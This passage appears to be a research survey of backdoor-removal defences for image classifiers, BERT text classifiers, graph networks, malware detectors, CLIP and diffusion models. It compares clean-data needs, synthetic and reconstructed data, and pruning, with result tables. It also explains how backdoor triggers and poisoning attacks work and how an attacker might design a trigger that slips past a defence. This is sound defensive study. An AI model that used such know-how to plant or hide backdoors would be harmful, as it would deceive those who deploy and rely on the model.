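They also tested models with several backdoors, which is relevant to the 1,000-target attack. One round of retraining was enough for two targets. With four, the ASR was still above 20% for three of them after the first round. A second round brought all four below 2.5% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. More targets may therefore require more retraining and reduce accuracy further, though results for four targets may not extend to 1,000.

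### Text classifiers and clean pretrained weights

For some text models, defenders can use the original pretrained weights in place of most of the clean data. Many text classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text and released publicly. If an attacker adds the backdoor while adapting BERT to a particular task, the defender can still download the original weights.

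Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, combined the two sets of weights:

$$w_{mix} = (1-m)\odot w_{pre} + m\odot w_{B}$$

Here $w_{pre}$ are the original weights, $w_B$ are the backdoored ones, and $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones that specifies which version of each weight to keep. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples. Some attacks hide the backdoor in the embedding of a rare trigger word, so the defender also restores the original embeddings of 200 words whose embeddings have changed by a suspiciously large amount given how common the words are.

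With 64 clean examples, this reduced the average ASR from 100% to between 12% and 18% on three tasks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by about two points. With two classes, some of the remaining ASR is ordinary error, because a model that is 90% accurate puts about 10% of non-target reviews in the target class even without a backdoor.

Both the backdoored and the original weights were necessary. Fine-tuning the backdoored model alone on the same 64 examples left ASR at almost 100%. Training the original BERT on them gave only 76% accuracy on one task, compared with about 90% for the mixture. The original weights preserve BERT's general knowledge of language, which 64 examples could not supply. They also give the defender safe weights to move the model towards, whereas D3 can only move it away from the backdoored weights.

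Harder tasks needed more examples. Zhang and colleagues also tested two tasks that compare a pair of sentences: deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a sentence answers a question. They allowed accuracy to fall to 80%. The table gives accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, for the backdoor that was hardest to remove, which uses a whole sentence as its trigger.

| Clean examples | Matching questions | Matching answers |
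|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.72 / 100.0 | 90.54 / 100.0 |
| 64 | 82.37 / 88.71 | 84.29 / 86.02 |
| 128 | 80.58 / 46.31 | 82.47 / 77.23 |
| 256 | 81.06 / 41.14 | 81.90 / 60.74 |
| 512 | 80.33 / 37.75 | 80.30 / 21.85 |

The final ASR for matching answers is close to that of a two-class model with 80% accuracy and no backdoor. So 512 examples were probably enough for that task, though accuracy fell by ten points. Fine-Pruning, which doesn't use the original weights, left an ASR of at least 94% on both tasks with the same 512 examples.

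Fine-mixing can't help if the attacker poisoned the pretrained model itself, or if the defender has no copy from a trusted source.

### Graph networks and search

A high percentage of clean data can still be a small number of samples. Graph neural networks classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules, and their datasets are often small. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning on PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 graphs in two classes, and concluded that it needs 20% clean data to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 25%. That is only about 223 graphs, fewer than a tenth of the images in a 5% sample of CIFAR-10.

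The conclusion also holds for only one of the three types of network tested. Fine-tuning with 20% clean data left an ASR of 22.86% on that type, 38.93% on the second and 63.42% on the third. The 25% threshold is also questionable. The first network was about 70% accurate, and a two-class model with that accuracy would put about 30% of non-target graphs in the target class without any trigger, so the backdoor in that network may already have stopped working.

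The paper's own method, GraphNAD, adapts NAD to graphs and also trains the student to copy how the teacher's features change from one layer to the next. With 3% clean data, or about 33 PROTEINS graphs, it reduced ASR to about 1.5% and kept accuracy above 69%. That ASR is suspiciously low for a model that misclassifies more than a quarter of ordinary graphs. The model may now rarely predict the target class for any graph, which would lower ASR even if the backdoor remained.

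Purification can fail even with a clean set almost as large as the original training set. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested a backdoored retriever, a model that finds documents for a question-answering system. They fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean samples, the same number of clean samples as in its backdoor training. The system's answers to questions containing the trigger were still much worse than its answers to ordinary questions.

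## Must the clean data match the original training data?

Clean data doesn't have to match the training data to remove a backdoor, but the model can lose much of its accuracy if the match is poor. The most direct evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' 2025 paper *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, which kept the clean set at 5% of the training data and varied only its source.

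They trained backdoored models on 95% of each dataset and held back the other 5%. They compared these held-out images with four other kinds of clean data:

- seen images, which come from the model's own training set, without the poisoned ones
- brightness-shifted images, with changes in brightness that the researchers had deliberately kept out of training
- synthetic images from generative models
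- external images, which are ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, LF, Input-aware, SSBA and SIG, all at a 10% poisoning rate. The defences were vanilla fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST, NAD, SAU, ANP and NPD (neural polarizer defence). NPD inserts a small trained layer to filter the trigger out of the network's features.

The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

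| Defence | Held-out | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| FST | 86.53 / 0.23 | 86.31 / 0.53 | 85.04 / 0.29 | 77.55 / 0.29 |
| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |
| ANP | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |
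| NPD | 87.85 / 0.20 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 |
| Average | 88.19 / 0.92 | 87.72 / 1.01 | 87.22 / 1.04 | 80.10 / 0.61 |

Vanilla fine-tuning lost another 12.3 points of accuracy when it used external images instead of held-out ones, but its ASR hardly changed. Every defence reduced ASR to 3.23% or less with all four sources. ANP's ASR of zero with external images isn't a better result than 1%, because a model with 82.74% accuracy should misclassify about 1.9% of other images as the target class through ordinary errors alone.

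In their abstract, Wei and colleagues call in-distribution data "essential for effective purification" and write that data from other sources significantly degrades the defence. For BadNets, however, such data degrades only accuracy, and the body of the paper reports that it sometimes removes a backdoor better than in-distribution data does.

The pattern is similar for other attacks. When Wei and colleagues ran FT-SAM with external images against six attacks, accuracy ended between 79.66% and 85.13%, and ASR was below 4% for every attack except Blended, where it was 10.07%. The external images probably did not cause that exception, because *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports an ASR of 11.61% for Blended after FT-SAM with CIFAR-10 images, with accuracy at 92.67%.

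Most of the 12-point difference in accuracy comes from the external images rather than from removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues applied vanilla fine-tuning to models that they had trained like the BadNets ones but without a working backdoor. Accuracy fell by only 0.13 points when the clean data came from CIFAR-10 itself. A model with no backdoor would probably lose about as much as the BadNets models if fine-tuned on the external images.

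### How much each kind of mismatch costs

Averaged over the six defences, accuracy was half a point lower with brightness-shifted images than with held-out images, one point lower with synthetic images and eight points lower with external images. Wei and colleagues also mapped the network's features with t-SNE and found that synthetic and external images both lay far from the training images. Distance on the map is evidently a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. SAU even kept more accuracy with synthetic images than with held-out ones.

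Wei and colleagues call all synthetic images "out-of-distribution" for simplicity, although they acknowledge that a good generator can produce images very close to the originals.

With external images, defences that change less of the network lost fewer points. NPD lost 3.5 and ANP lost 6.3, compared with 10.5 for FT-SAM and 12.3 for vanilla fine-tuning. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) trains only the last layer, which limits overfitting to a small clean set.

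### Why images the model has already seen can remove less

Wei and colleagues found that seen images, meaning those the model was trained on, preserved accuracy best with every defence. But they were less effective at removing some backdoors, most clearly when vanilla fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. By their classification, NAD, ANP, FT-SAM, SAU and BackdoorBench all used seen images for their clean sets, so a defender who collects new photographs may remove more of the backdoor than the published tables suggest, and lose more accuracy.

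The difference probably comes from how well the model already fits the images. Suppose it classifies 99.9% of its training images and 91% of held-out images correctly. It would then misclassify two or three images in a clean set of 2,500 training images, but about 225 in a held-out set of the same size. Misclassified images produce large gradients, so held-out images move the weights further from their backdoored starting point. The model fits external images even less well, so they should move the weights further still. External images also train the model to classify a different kind of picture, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

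These larger gradients are not specific to the trigger, so the benefit is unreliable. Wei and colleagues found that where seen images already worked well, unseen images made the attack success rate more variable and sometimes raised it.

Other studies also found that new data helps removal. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that brief training on unseen clean data suppresses triggers that cover the whole image, and attributes this to features those triggers share with ordinary images. Shared features can't be the whole explanation, because the Blended trigger also covers the whole image, yet it survived vanilla fine-tuning almost intact in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*. The two results are compatible if that fine-tuning used clean images the model had already seen.

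*Context is the Key* (2024) studied vision transformers that learn tasks from examples in their input. It found that fine-tuning on more data removed more of the backdoor, even when that data differed from the data used in the attack.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, tested how the size of the shift affects a backdoor's survival. They trained a backdoored classifier on half of CIFAR-10, then updated it 15 times with images from the other half, changing the hue slightly more each time. They counted how many updates the backdoor survived with an ASR above 50%. The larger the change in hue at each step, the fewer updates the backdoor survived. They found the same with handwritten digits rotated a little further at each update.

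Accuracy stayed high throughout, unlike in the results for external images, but the two studies tested their models differently. Li and colleagues tested each updated model on images with the same shift as its latest training data, whereas Wei and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on CIFAR-10. The clean set needs to resemble the images the model will classify in use. If those have changed since the original training, exactly matching the old data is no longer best.

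### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues propose a way to reduce the accuracy loss without any of the original data. Guided Input Calibration (GIC) alters each clean image slightly so that the backdoored model classifies it correctly with more confidence. The defender then runs an ordinary purification method on the altered images. The objective is

$$\min_{g:\,\lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_p\le\delta}\;\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{aux}}\ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

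Here $D_{aux}$ is the clean set, $f$ is the backdoored model with its weights fixed, and $g$ is the alteration. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the altered image its correct label $y_i$, and $\delta$ limits the size of the alteration. In the experiments, $g$ added a separate perturbation to each image. Each perturbation started at zero, was optimised for 100 steps, and could change a pixel value by at most 0.1.

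GIC is the reverse of adversarial unlearning methods such as SAU, which look for perturbations that make the model wrong.

When vanilla fine-tuning used external images against the BadNets attack, GIC raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06%, closing about 70% of the accuracy gap between external and held-out images. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of six defences and four data sources, though the gain with held-out images was never much more than one percentage point.

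ASR rose in 15 of the 24 combinations. The largest rise was for FST with brightness-shifted images, from 0.53% to 1.52%, and ASR after GIC never exceeded 1.76%. These changes are too small to matter for BadNets, but the account of seen images would predict a slight rise. GIC turns unfamiliar images into ones the model already fits, so the gradients shrink and the weights move less. Wei and colleagues give a similar explanation.

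They also tested GIC with FT-SAM on other attacks and datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

| Training data and clean set | Attack | Without GIC | With GIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, external images | BadNets | 79.66 / 0.80 | 86.99 / 1.31 |
| | Blended | 80.45 / 10.07 | 88.71 / 10.47 |
| | Input-aware | 85.13 / 1.58 | 90.54 / 1.36 |
| | SIG | 80.87 / 0.63 | 85.13 / 1.33 |
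| | LF | 82.36 / 3.32 | 89.77 / 3.53 |
| | WaNet | 83.64 / 1.60 | 89.72 / 1.79 |
| GTSRB, synthetic images | BadNets | 90.08 / 0.43 | 96.62 / 0.35 |
| | Blended | 88.41 / 0.76 | 92.02 / 1.35 |
| | Input-aware | 93.42 / 0.89 | 96.04 / 0.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet, synthetic images | BadNets | 15.39 / 0.04 | 39.62 / 0.09 |
| | Blended | 18.56 / 0.16 | 43.06 / 0.36 |
| | Input-aware | 22.02 / 1.95 | 45.02 / 1.57 |

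On Tiny ImageNet, GIC more than doubled the accuracy for each attack but still left the model badly damaged. For comparison, a pruned Tiny ImageNet model in the 2023 paper on SAU retained 53.84% accuracy. The low ASRs are also weak evidence of purification, because with 200 classes, even a model that is wrong 85% of the time would predict the target class for only about 0.4% of images.

The failure on Tiny ImageNet probably has more to do with those particular synthetic images than with synthetic images in general. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports that D3 lost less than half a point of accuracy on each of three CIFAR-10 attacks when 2,500 generated images replaced the usual clean set. For Tiny ImageNet, a generator has to represent each class well with only 25 images. Small pixel changes can make the model process an image more like its training data, but they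 can't add the variety that the set lacks.

### The danger of using a backdoored model as the guide

GIC alters clean images to raise the backdoored model's confidence in the correct label, but that model also confidently assigns triggered images to the target class. If the target class is airplane, GIC could raise confidence on clean airplane images by adding something that resembles the trigger. Fine-tuning on those images would then train the model again to associate the trigger with "airplane". For images of other classes, the trigger would lower confidence in the correct label, so GIC should avoid it.

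*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. Its method uses out-of-distribution images to search for perturbations that act like a trigger in a backdoored CLIP model. Briefly fine-tuning the model on perturbed images with correct labels brought ASR below 10% for every attack tested, so the perturbations must have worked much like the real triggers. Unlike GIC, this search is designed to find a backdoor, but both methods find their perturbations by following the backdoored model's gradients.

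Wei and colleagues rely on the size limit to prevent the problem. The limit rules out an exact copy of BadNets' white square on most images, since turning a dark pixel white changes it by far more than 0.1. It offers less protection against faint triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Blended with an overlay strength of 0.1 replaces each pixel with 90% of its old value plus 10% of the overlay. This can't change any pixel by more than 0.1, so the whole trigger fits within the limit.

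Their theoretical argument doesn't exclude the danger either. It considers a two-class model that multiplies an image's features $\phi$ by weights $W$ to get a score. Suppose the model gives the altered image $g(x)$ and some training image $x'$ the same probability $p$ of belonging to their class. Then

$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2 \le 4M^2-\frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

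where $M$ is the greatest length a feature list can have. Equal probabilities mean equal scores, so the two lists can differ only in directions that don't affect the score. The higher the confidence, the less length remains for those directions. With $M=10$ and $\lVert W\rVert=1$, the features can be up to 20 apart at $p=0.5$, 19.5 apart at 0.9 and 7.8 apart at 0.9999, so the guarantee is weak unless the model is extremely confident.

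More importantly, the argument depends only on the model's confidence in $x'$. A poisoned training image can satisfy the condition just as a clean one can, and a backdoored model is usually very confident about poisoned images. The bound guarantees that $x'$ has some similarity to the training data, but that data includes the poisoned images.

The measured results are more reassuring. Wei and colleagues report that the altered images don't show the characteristics of poisoned ones, even for attacks that change images only slightly. Blended, the attack the limit protects against least, had almost the same final ASR with and without GIC. But an attacker who expected GIC could choose a trigger that fits within the limit, and the defender couldn't measure ASR to check whether the backdoor had grown stronger.

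### Reused data in malware classifiers

Results from malware detection suggest that the drawback of seen data depends on the purification method. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify programs as malicious or benign from features such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker's trigger is a set of feature values that makes the network classify malware as benign.

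PBP (post-training backdoor purification) has two stages. The defender first trains a new network on the clean set while forcing the averages and variances inside it to match those recorded in the backdoored model. The defender treats the neurons with the largest gradients during this training as suspect. The defender then adds random noise to the backdoored model's weights and fine-tunes it, reversing the direction of the updates to the suspect neurons at every other step.

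Nguyen and colleagues kept the clean set at 10% of the size of the training set and varied how much of it came from the model's own training data. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, switching from entirely new samples to entirely reused ones lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.89% to 0.03% and accuracy from 96.86% to 95.92%. On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, the same switch lowered ASR from 17.58% to 14.47% and hardly changed accuracy.

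Clean data the model had already seen in training removed the backdoor at least as well as new data, but didn't preserve accuracy better. This differs from what Wei and colleagues found with images, probably because PBP moves the weights with noise and reversed updates rather than relying on the data to move them. Vanilla fine-tuning on a clean set of the same size left ASR at almost 100% on both datasets at the same 5% poisoning rate.

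The EMBER figures require careful interpretation. Even a model with no backdoor classified about 70% of the triggered malware as benign, because the attacker had chosen feature values typical of harmless programs. Reducing ASR to 15% must therefore have involved more than undoing the poisoning, and Nguyen and colleagues note that PBP makes the model misclassify more harmless programs as malware.

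### Class balance and variety

The mix of classes in the clean set mattered much more than whether the set reused the original training data. About one in ten apps in AndroZoo is malware. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malware in the clean set while keeping the set's total size the same. Before purification, accuracy was 98.59% and the attack success rate was 99.72%.

| Malware per benign app | Malware share of clean set | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
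|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 96.12 | 49.15 |
| 0.04 | 3.8% | 96.92 | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 7.4% | 96.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.12 | 10.7% | 97.53 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 13.0% | 97.26 | 0.07 |

In a clean set of roughly 9,800 apps, PBP removed only about half of the backdoor when just under 1% of the apps (about 100) were malware. It removed nearly all of the backdoor when 3.8% (about 380) were. Having enough samples of the scarce class may matter more than the exact proportions.

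Malware, the scarce class, was also the class the attacker wanted to disguise. A clean set that is 99% benign gives the model very few examples of malware, and most of the model's updates reinforce the benign label the attacker wants. A shortage of benign apps might have had a different effect, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test one.

The failure barely showed in accuracy, which was less than a point lower at the 1% malware share than at 7.4%, because a model can do well on AndroZoo mainly by recognising benign apps. A defender who purifies an image classifier with external photographs can detect the damage by testing accuracy on suitable images, but one with too little malware would see high accuracy even though the backdoor still worked half of the time.

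On EMBER, where the original training set was half malware, imbalance also hurt accuracy. Reducing the malware share of the clean set from 50% to 9% lowered accuracy from 96.41% to 83.21% and doubled ASR to 35.02%. ASR was uneven between those extremes, at 29.03% with 37.5% malware and 21.31% with 17%.

Variety within a class may also matter. AndroZoo's training set contained 323 malware families. When the clean set included only three of them, PBP left ASR at 100% and reduced accuracy to 91.95%. With about 30 families, ASR was 0.62%. But Nguyen and colleagues removed families by deleting their samples, so the three-family set probably also had much less malware, and PBP's failure could be due to less variety, fewer examples, or both.

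## Can generated, reconstructed or unlabelled data replace it, or can one do without data?

A defender without a suitable clean set can often still remove a backdoor, but only by trusting something else, such as an image generator, unlabelled photographs or a clean copy of the base model. Some of these substitutes do about as well as real labelled data in published tests. Pruning that uses only the suspect model's weights is less dependable.

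### Generated images and captions

Singh and colleagues tested PAR, their defence for CLIP, with image–caption pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from text-to-image models. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and caption retrieval on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For retrieval, the clean score is how often the model ranks a correct caption in its top five, and ASR is how often the attacker's target appears in the top five. Each cell gives the clean score, then ASR, in per cent.

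| Attack | Clean pairs | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | No defence | 59.8 / 99.1 | 72.5 / 98.9 |
| | 250,000 real | 54.4 / 50.1 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0 / 15.9 | 71.0 / 22.6 |
| | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0 / 3.7 | 69.4 / 8.8 |
| "Watermarked" text overlay | No defence | 59.3 / 99.8 | 71.8 / 99.8 |
| | 250,000 real | 56.1 / 37.3 | 70.2 / 45.4 |
| | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5 / 5.9 | 70.2 / 15.1 |
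| | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3 / 5.2 | 70.2 / 11.0 |

Purifying with 250,000 synthetic image-caption pairs left a much lower attack success rate than purifying with as many real pairs, but ImageNet accuracy was also four to seven points lower. Retrieval scores were no worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the better captions in SynthCLIP, the synthetic dataset.

PAR can also reach a lower ASR with real pairs if the defender raises its distance threshold and accepts less accuracy, so the lower ASR doesn't show that synthetic pairs are better at removing backdoors. When Singh and colleagues varied the threshold on another CLIP model, the two kinds of data gave similar trade-offs between ASR and accuracy, with slightly better accuracy for the real pairs. The gain from 500,000 synthetic pairs may also come partly from longer training.

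Here the text-to-image model replaces the clean set as the thing the defender has to trust.

### A backdoored generator's own output

A defender repairing an image generator can use the model itself to generate training data. Diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. Attacks on them put the trigger in the noise. For example, if the attacker adds a white square to the noise, the model produces the same picture, chosen by the attacker, every time.

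An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, begin by searching for the trigger, which takes only random noise. The network $M$ predicts the noise in its input, and the backdoor shifts that prediction in the direction of the trigger. The defender therefore looks for a pattern $\tau$ that produces such a shift:

$$\min_{\tau}\;\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\rVert$$

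Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda$ is the size of the shift relative to $\tau$ (0.5 for one main type of model). The defender then freezes a copy of the model and trains the original to respond to $\epsilon+\tau$ as the copy responds to $\epsilon$, while keeping its response to plain noise unchanged.

This part of the method needs no images, and it disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates. But a second search found another pattern that still made the model generate the target image. Longer training might have removed that pattern too, while lowering image quality somewhat, so An and colleagues added ordinary training on images. They used either 10% of the real training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10) or the same number of images generated by the backdoored model. In three plotted comparisons, the ASR curves for real and generated images coincided, and image quality changed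 similarly.

Fine-tuning on the real 10% without the recovered trigger left ASR close to 100%. The full method cut ASR by an average of 99% across 296 backdoored models.

The generated images don't carry this backdoor because its trigger is in the input noise, and the defender starts from noise without it. But if a generator were used to make data for purifying a classifier, an attacker who controlled it could train it to draw the classifier's trigger into ordinary pictures, which *Elijah* doesn't test.

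### Reconstructing images from a classifier

A defender can generate images from a classifier by searching for inputs that it confidently assigns to a given class. This is model inversion, which privacy researchers study as a way to extract training data. The simplest form adjusts the pixels of an image $x$ to minimise the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ for class $y$. The result usually looks like noise, because many meaningless patterns also produce confident predictions.

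Later versions search only among pictures that a separate generator $G$ can produce. They look for an input $z$ such that the picture $G(z)$ looks realistic and the classifier assigns it to class $y$. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) used such pictures as the clean set for I-BAU, the adversarial unlearning method. On GTSRB traffic signs, purifying with reconstructions that looked almost perfect still left an average ASR more than ten times as high as purifying with real images.

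Chen and colleagues found that small perturbations unrelated to the trigger could change the model's answers on the reconstructed images. When I-BAU searched for something that acted like the trigger, it tended to find and remove those perturbations instead. The reconstructions also fitted the model less well than real training images, so they produced larger gradients, and accuracy fell quickly during purification.

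Their method, FRED, adds a term to the search for each problem:

$$L_{dp}=-\cos\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z)+\delta)\big),\qquad L_{mp}=\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(G(z)),y)\big\rVert_1$$

$L_{dp}$ is low when the model gives similar outputs with and without the perturbation $\delta$. FRED keeps updating $\delta$ to find the most disruptive perturbation, so that the images become resistant to it. $L_{mp}$ is low when the image produces small gradients on the weights $\theta$, as real training images do. This loss has much the same purpose as Guided Input Calibration, which alters clean images to suit the backdoored model.

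Neither term is enough alone. In one test, a heavy weight on $L_{dp}$ cut ASR to 2% but left accuracy at 72%, while a heavy weight on $L_{mp}$ kept accuracy at 97% but left ASR at 37%.

The next table gives clean accuracy and then ASR on GTSRB, in per cent. The CLP column shows the pruning method that uses no images. Every other column shows I-BAU with 20 images per class, or 860 in all. Smooth is another name for the LF attack.

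| Attack | Real images | Pixel search | Generator search | FRED | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible, L0 | 98 / 3 | 88 / 8 | 93 / 9 | 95 / 2 | 94 / 2 |
| Invisible, L2 | 98 / 6 | 95 / 6 | 94 / 48 | 94 / 1 | 94 / 1 |
| Smooth | 98 / 10 | 82 / 5 | 96 / 3 | 97 / 2 | 18 / 2 |
| WaNet | 94 / 5 | 17 / 97 | 81 / 16 | 94 / 5 | 1 / 99 |
| Input-aware | 97 / 2 | 45 / 11 | 89 / 11 | 91 / 10 | 92 / 10 |
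| Trojan square | 96 / 1 | 45 / 16 | 86 / 10 | 94 / 6 | 81 / 23 |
| Trojan watermark | 96 / 1 | 62 / 9 | 84 / 30 | 87 / 9 | 87 / 12 |
| Blended | 96 / 8 | 68 / 55 | 82 / 48 | 92 / 22 | 75 / 85 |

On this dataset, FRED averages 93% accuracy and 7% ASR, against about 97% and 4.5% for real images, so Chen and colleagues are slightly generous in describing it as mostly on par with real images. FRED is still far better than the ordinary generator search, which averages 88% and 22%.

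FRED also helps a defender who has a few real images, because another term can pull the reconstructions towards those images' features. Against the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, one real image per class gave 52% accuracy and an ASR of 18%. Adding 20 reconstructed images per class raised accuracy to 85% and lowered ASR to 1%, slightly better than using 20 real images per class.

### Can reconstructions contain the trigger?

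Like Guided Input Calibration, model inversion could put the trigger into images of the target class, because a backdoored model guides the search.

Chen and colleagues reconstructed 100 images per class from models poisoned with several attacks. A trigger detector that had made no errors on its test set found no triggers in these images. It still found none after the researchers adjusted the images to be as close as possible to triggered versions of themselves, so the generator apparently couldn't produce the trigger.

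That generator had learned from clean images. When the researchers poisoned 1% or 2% of its training data, the detector still found nothing, and with 50% poisoned, it flagged only 2% of reconstructions. They also prove that a properly trained generator can't produce triggered images, but the proof assumes that training reaches an exact equilibrium, which may not happen in practice.

These tests looked for the attacker's own pattern. An and colleagues found that the triggers they recovered from diffusion models usually differed from the real ones but still worked. A reconstruction might therefore activate a classifier's backdoor without containing anything the detector would detect. The low final ASRs suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for most of the attacks tested. A search over raw pixels has no generator to restrict it, so these results don't rule out the problem there.

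FRED replaces the clean set with a generator trained on related images. These were traffic signs from another collection for GTSRB, photographs from STL-10 for CIFAR-10, and other faces for a face classifier. A defender with an unusual task may have no related images to train on.

### Images without labels

Collecting images is often easier than labelling them. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the backdoored model as a teacher and trains a student to reproduce its outputs on clean, unlabelled images. Since these images contain no trigger, the teacher mostly behaves normally on them.

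The student starts as a copy of the teacher with about 20% of its weights replaced by random ones. Most of these are in the later layers, where randomising does more damage to the backdoor and less to ordinary features. Both networks turn their score $z_k$ for each class into a probability,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes the less likely classes count for more. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. No correct label enters the calculation. The random weights break up the backdoor, and the images serve to restore accuracy.

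Pang and colleagues gave every method 2,500 images that the models had not seen in training, and gave every method except their own the labels too. The figures are clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent, averaged over six attacks with 14 models per attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.74 / 97.18 | 97.91 / 97.48 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 91.98 / 21.31 | 99.81 / 54.87 |
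| Fine-Pruning | 92.25 / 22.55 | 99.72 / 51.82 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 87.69 / 3.04 | 99.68 / 27.19 |
| ANP | 90.14 / 1.56 | 95.84 / 16.29 |
| NAD | 91.82 / 11.26 | 99.83 / 31.83 |
| I-BAU | 91.19 / 10.47 | 99.75 / 5.27 |
| Distillation without labels | 91.59 / 3.74 | 97.05 / 0.54 |

Doing without labels did little harm on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, most labelled methods raised accuracy by almost two points because the model learned from new, correctly labelled images. A student trained to match its teacher's outputs can't gain accuracy this way, but it had by far the lowest ASR.

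The method was weakest on WaNet. On CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 9.86%, compared with 0.98% for vanilla fine-tuning, and doubling the number of images raised the rate to 16.67%.

Pang and colleagues also purified the CIFAR-10 models with unrelated pictures. With 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, accuracy averaged 91.06%, half a point lower than with CIFAR-10 images. Wei and colleagues' labelled defences lost about eight points with external photographs. The difference may come from the labels, because fine-tuning trains the model to assign each unrelated picture to a definite class, while distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's output, however uncertain.

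Removal was less reliable with unrelated pictures. With Tiny ImageNet, average ASR rose from 3.74% to 15.32%, mainly because Blended's ASR stayed at 61.75%. With pictures of traffic signs, WaNet's ASR stayed at 83.89% and average accuracy dropped to 82.59%. Adding more pictures from Tiny ImageNet, or from a more varied set that Pang and colleagues built from ImageNet, raised ASR for Blended, SIG and WaNet. They suspect that some of the pictures contain faint noise that resembles those triggers. This noise would make the teacher predict the target label, and the student would learn to do the same.

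Data-free distillation trains a new student model on a teacher's answers to synthetic or unrelated images when the original training data is unavailable. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) studied ten attacks on this method and found that the teacher's backdoor could pass to the student even when the unrelated images contained no triggers. Distillation alone therefore doesn't purify a model. The paper's defence, ABD, is designed to keep suspicious samples away from the teacher during distillation, then synthesise any backdoor the student may have learned and remove it through further training.

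Unlabelled images also need to come from a trustworthy source. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, planted a backdoor in a student model whose teacher was clean. The attack adds the trigger to images and alters them so that the clean teacher assigns them to the target class. The student then learns to associate the trigger with that class, even though the attacker supplies no labels.

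### Pruning from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) uses no images. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a small trigger can change a model's answer only if some part of the network reacts to it very strongly. They look for such parts among the channels, the separate outputs of a layer's filters.

A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input image that caused it. Computing it exactly is impractical, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

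$$\lVert F^{(l)}_k\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\;\le\;\lVert w^{(l)}_k\rVert\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w^{(l)}_k$ are the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can amplify its input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender can rank them by their own weights alone. CLP removes each channel whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. If the values followed a normal distribution and $u$ were 3, a layer of 512 channels would lose fewer than one on average, so the rule mainly affects genuine outliers.

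Zheng and colleagues checked the idea on a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with BadNets. They measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger, and the channels that changed most also tended to have unusually high bounds.

The same bound suggests that the method can fail against triggers that alter the whole image. A channel with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$ when a trigger changes the image by $\delta$. To move a channel by 10 units, a trigger of size 1 needs an $L$ of at least 10, but a trigger of size 10 needs an $L$ of only 1. Small changes across the whole image can add up to a large $\lVert\delta\rVert$, so such a trigger can work through channels with an ordinary $L$.

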